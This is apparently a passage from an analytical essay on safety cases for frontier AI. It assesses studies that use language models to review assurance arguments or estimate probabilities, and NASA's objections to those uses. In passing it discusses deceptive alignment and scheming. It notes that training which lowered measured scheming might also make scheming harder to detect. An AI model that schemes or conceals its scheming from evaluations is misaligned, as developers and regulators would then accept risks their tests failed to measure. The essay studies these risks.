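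The principle works less well for the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers, because it needs either a finite estimate of the harm or a separate decision about what level of risk society will tolerate. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and suggest that the principle eases this difficulty. But if the harm were infinite, no cost of reducing its probability would be disproportionate, and the developer could never stop reducing the risk.

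OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines address part of the critique that appeared six months earlier. They apply before training continues and cover incident investigations as well as technical safeguards. Zhao's framework likewise covers a system from its data to its live use.

A safety case that covers a system's whole life still needs reliable evaluators. Aircraft engineers can often predict the effect of a design change, whereas AI developers usually find out what a change in training has done by testing the model. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal methods can handle general-purpose neural networks. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and treat the remainder as a risk that the developer might accept. The figure for that remainder is only as reliable as the method used to measure it. If the new training also made scheming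 harder to recognise, the developer would be accepting more scheming than the tests had measured.

One example safety case, written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has the top goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It considers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer using this structure would probably use model-graded tests at all three points. If one judge graded them all, a single blind spot could weaken every branch of the argument, so the confidence argument for that judge would need to be correspondingly strong.

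## Language models as reviewers of safety cases, and NASA's objections

Developers and regulators can also use a language model to review the safety case itself. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. With that much to read, human reviewers may check little more than the presentation. A model can read it all quickly, but its assessment may change from run to run, and there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. How much these problems matter depends on whether the model can only raise doubts or can also approve the case.

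### Four review criteria turned into prompts

Yu and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of the four steps that the GSN standard recommends to human reviewers. The reviewer traces how claims and evidence connect, looks for structural errors such as circular arguments, checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and then looks for reasons to doubt the argument. The prompts use fixed forms for the findings, such as Issue(G3, text) for a problem with goal G3 and Defeaters(D1, doubt, G3) for a doubt about it.

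They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases. These covered a lane management system for cars, part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump for pain relief and a messaging server. Each model reviewed every case on each criterion with three kinds of prompt: a plain description of the criterion, the same description with step-by-step instructions, and the instructions with a worked example. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

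Each review rated the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The ratings showed little agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative for nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt. Every model's average was between 2.5 and 3.75, whatever the criterion or prompt, but reviewers can have similar averages and still disagree about individual cases. If one reviewer rates four cases 2, 3, 2, 3 and another rates them 3, 2, 3, 2, both average 2.5 but disagree on every case.

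Kappa is a harsh measure here because it treats a 2 against a 3 the same as a 1 against a 5. Four cases is also a very small sample. Even so, a regulator could not rely on a rating that depends so much on the choice of model. The published averages also don't show how often a model changed its own rating over the five runs.

One of the researchers then scored all 960 reviews, using guidelines worked out with a colleague. The table shows those scores averaged over the four models and four criteria, where lower is better.

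| Quality of the review | Plain prompt | Instructions and worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness (concrete descriptions of problems and fixes) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Coherence (freedom from invented or false statements) | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Usefulness to the author of the case | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The fuller prompt made the reviews much more detailed, but only somewhat more useful and hardly more truthful. A reader who took detail as a sign of quality would trust the reviews too much. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would probably score better.

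Some of the mistakes were about simple facts. The pump's safety case uses the label G3 for two goals, one supported by evidence and one unsupported. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. All four models also missed some duplicate labels and some unsupported goals. A short conventional program could find all of these, so there is little reason to have a language model look for them. Other false alarms arose because the models had not received the documents that the safety cases cite.

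Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

### Fifty copies of one model as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues used language models for a narrower task, which was to estimate probabilities for the lowest-level claims in a safety case and for the doubts about them. Human experts often differ on such figures, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce them. The researchers therefore adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own:

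1. Fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics", estimate a probability.
2. A program calculates the average and the standard deviation, and stops if the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points.
3. Otherwise, every instance receives the results and estimates again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average that favours instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

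The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The researchers then applied the method to eight doubts about the cyber misuse template and ran it ten times. The standard deviation between runs was 4 to 7 points, and they present this consistency as an advantage over human judgement.

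But as with reruns of one judge prompt, averaging reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose each instance's estimate has a shared error, typically 10 points, that comes from what the model has learned, and a random error of the same size. Averaging 50 instances cuts the random part to 1.4 points, so the averages from repeated runs will agree closely, but the typical error of each average is still about 10.1 points. Assigning roles changes the prompt but doesn't give the instances any new knowledge.

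The procedure also creates some of the agreement, because instances see each other's answers before they revise their own. An instance that repeated the same wrong figure in every round would get the most weight.

Good calibration on Metaculus is limited evidence too. If 40% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones will happen. Metaculus questions also have outcomes to check the forecasts against. The panel gave 71% to one of the eight doubts, that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring", but no future event would clearly prove that figure right or wrong.

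Barrett and colleagues wanted to use the estimates to help decide which doubts to tackle first. The panel's estimates were 19% for the doubt about models scheming and between 62% and 73% for the other seven. With a spread of 4 to 7 points between runs, the order of those seven could easily change.

Disagreement within the panel may be more informative. On the Metaculus questions, the instances' answers tended to vary more when the panel was wrong, though the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). A developer could send the questions on which the instances disagree most to human experts. Barrett and colleagues expect a mixed panel of people and models to do better.

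### What NASA's researchers found in 14 studies

The most detailed objections come from NASA's Langley Research Center. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 works, including workshop papers, preprints and theses. Seven proposed using language models to write arguments, six to generate defeaters and four to translate arguments into formal logic, with some overlap. The survey concluded that the studies had not shown that the proposed uses work. NASA's earlier critique of methods for quantifying confidence, which Graydon co-wrote, reached a similar verdict.

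Eight of the works reported a test of efficacy. Graydon and Lehman sort the tests into three kinds and find fault with each:

- **Knowledge checks** quiz the model about safety-case notations, for example on whether an element can have several others beneath it. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online, and knowing them does not show that the model can assess an argument.
- **Replication checks** compare the model's output with something people wrote earlier. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those on the human list. But the examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-offs, so a model might simply have reproduced them. They were also small academic examples that leave out much of what real certification requires.
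- **Comparative studies** rank models or prompts against each other, which helps to refine a method but does not establish that even the best one is good enough.

The later study by Yu and colleagues has the last of these limits. It shows that DeepSeek-R1 wrote better reviews than the other three models, but it does not show how many serious flaws DeepSeek-R1 would miss in a real safety case.

#### Indifference to truth

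Graydon and Lehman also argue that language models are the wrong kind of tool. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In their view, a model reproduces patterns from its training text without grasping the principles behind them. When they searched Google for safety cases for "PES", meaning programmable electronic systems, the AI overview shifted to personal protective equipment such as masks and gloves.

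NASA expects language models to fail worst in unusual cases. Digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can’t be trusted* quotes an example from NASA's March 2025 report, a Lotus car that can travel underwater. An engineer would see at once that the industry's usual ratings for keeping water out might not apply. A model that had learned from safety arguments for ordinary cars might accept those ratings.

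If this is right, asking the model ten times and averaging the answers would not help much, because each answer would draw on the same arguments about ordinary cars.

The description fits some models better than others. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as working code, so some of their training does depend on whether an answer is correct. But a program can check few of the steps in a safety argument. For example, no automatic test can establish that a list of hazards is complete.

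#### People as supervisors

Graydon and Lehman have other objections that would hold even if models reasoned well. They regard the engineers, the model and the certifier as one system and care about its overall performance. Once a model drafts or reviews the safety argument, the engineers' job changes from working through the argument to supervising the model. Nobody knows how well people do this, and having the tool may lead them to take short cuts. Using a model may not save much money either, because it mainly saves typing and the expensive part of a safety argument is the thinking.

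Graydon and Lehman list 14 research questions, such as whether engineers would still notice evidence against a claim, whether they would look for more evidence when they need it, and what would happen to the total cost of certification. They want experiments that measure how people perform with the tool. These experiments should compare it with other aids as well as with unaided reviewers, because a checklist of common defeaters might work just as well.

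The NASA report also rejects putting the tools into service and seeing what happens. A company could most safely try them on systems where failures do little harm, but it usually monitors those systems less closely, so it would learn the least about whether the tools worked. This objection seems strong, because a missed flaw in a safety argument may not cause an accident for years, and by then few people would trace the accident to the review.

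### How often human reviewers disagree

One reply to NASA is that human reviewers are inconsistent as well. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured this on defeaters that a language model had written for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored three parts of each defeater as absent, generic or specific. Their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was low:

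| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where in the argument | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two experts gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, because both experts gave most defeaters the top score.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) found similar disagreement in a related task. Five experts judged whether reported mismatches between a program and its written specification were genuine. They were unanimous on only six of 18, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.13. Some of them disagreed about which behaviour the specification ought to preserve, which more careful reading would not have resolved. On the simpler question of whether a test was relevant, three reviewers had a kappa of 0.77.

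These results make it unreasonable to reject a model only because its answers vary. They do not show that a model reviews as well as a person, and neither study measured how often people disagree about whether to accept a whole safety case. Human disagreement can also be productive, because two engineers who differ can go back to the design and find out which of them has misunderstood it.

Rohlinger and colleagues propose replacing the experts' scoring with a trained classifier, which reached an average F1 score of 0.84. It would score more consistently than two people. But they trained it on defeaters that both experts had scored the same way, so it learned from the clearer cases and may be least reliable on the ones the experts disagreed about.

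### Raising doubts and granting approval

A better reply is to limit what the model may do. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a method in which a model proposes defeaters and engineers decide what to do about them. An invented defeater then causes "false doubt rather than false confidence", which wastes time but does not make the system less safe.

In one study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's defeaters (doubts about the argument) to their assurance cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people, and about 30% came only from the model. In a separate assessment of 171 defeaters, only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. These results are encouraging, although a defeater that a practitioner accepts is not necessarily important.

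Variation between runs can help when a language model reviews a safety case. Suppose the model raises a particular valid doubt in 30% of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that it raises the doubt at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Engineers can then read the combined list of doubts from all five runs.

The same variation is dangerous in a model that can approve a safety case. If the model rejects a flawed case 80% of the time, a developer who submits the case five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one approval.

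#### When added doubts make a review worse

Viger's reply holds only if people keep looking for flaws as hard as before. Suppose human reviewers find 80% of serious flaws by themselves, and the model finds half of those they miss. Together they find 90%. If the reviewers come to rely on the model and find only 50% themselves, the total falls to 75%, which is worse than the 80% they found without it. In this example, adding the model helps only if the reviewers still find more than 60% of the flaws themselves.

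Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing their own list of doubts before they see the model's. The practitioners in Viger's study found the tool especially useful as a check after a first pass.

False doubts can also make engineers overconfident. Viger's tool is based on eliminative argumentation, in which engineers gain confidence in a claim by resolving doubts about it. If a model supplies trivial doubts, engineers can easily look thorough by resolving them.

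The other danger is that a manager accepts a safety case because the model found nothing wrong with it. The model has then in effect approved the case. The prompts that Yu and colleagues wrote encourage managers to treat a lack of findings as approval, because they require a model that finds no issues to explain why the case is perfect. The hospital prototype could mislead an anaesthetist in the same way, by reporting a high agreement score when every agent had missed the same risk.

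Viger also describes using a model to identify the parts of an assurance case that need revision after a system update, and lists the omission of critical parts as a risk. If the model missed a part, engineers who revised only the parts it listed would leave an outdated claim in place. This use therefore needs evidence about what the model misses.

#### The evidence each role needs

If a model only raises doubts, a developer has to show that it raises enough valid ones to justify the time spent reading its output, and that human reviewers do not become less careful when they use it. Researchers could test both by giving similar teams the same safety cases, with known flaws in them, and counting how many flaws each team finds with the model, with a checklist or with neither.

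A model that can approve safety cases must accept only a small share of flawed ones. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, a regulator would need to test the model on 59 different flawed cases and find no wrong approvals. Yu and colleagues had only four cases, with no agreed verdict on any of them, and rerunning the models did not add to that number. Researchers could create more flawed cases by planting flaws in sound ones, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

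Some engineers are trying to remove the variation in answers. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) present what they call deterministic AI reviewers for the software requirements of Nvidia's DriveOS, and classify them as tools under the car-safety standard ISO 26262. People oversee the reviewers, which check the output of other AI systems.

If the reviewer were deterministic, a developer could not get a rejected document approved by resubmitting it unchanged. The developer could still reword the argument until it passed, without making the system any safer. A regulator using such a reviewer would therefore need to keep every rejected version and ask what had changed in the system between the last rejection and the approval.
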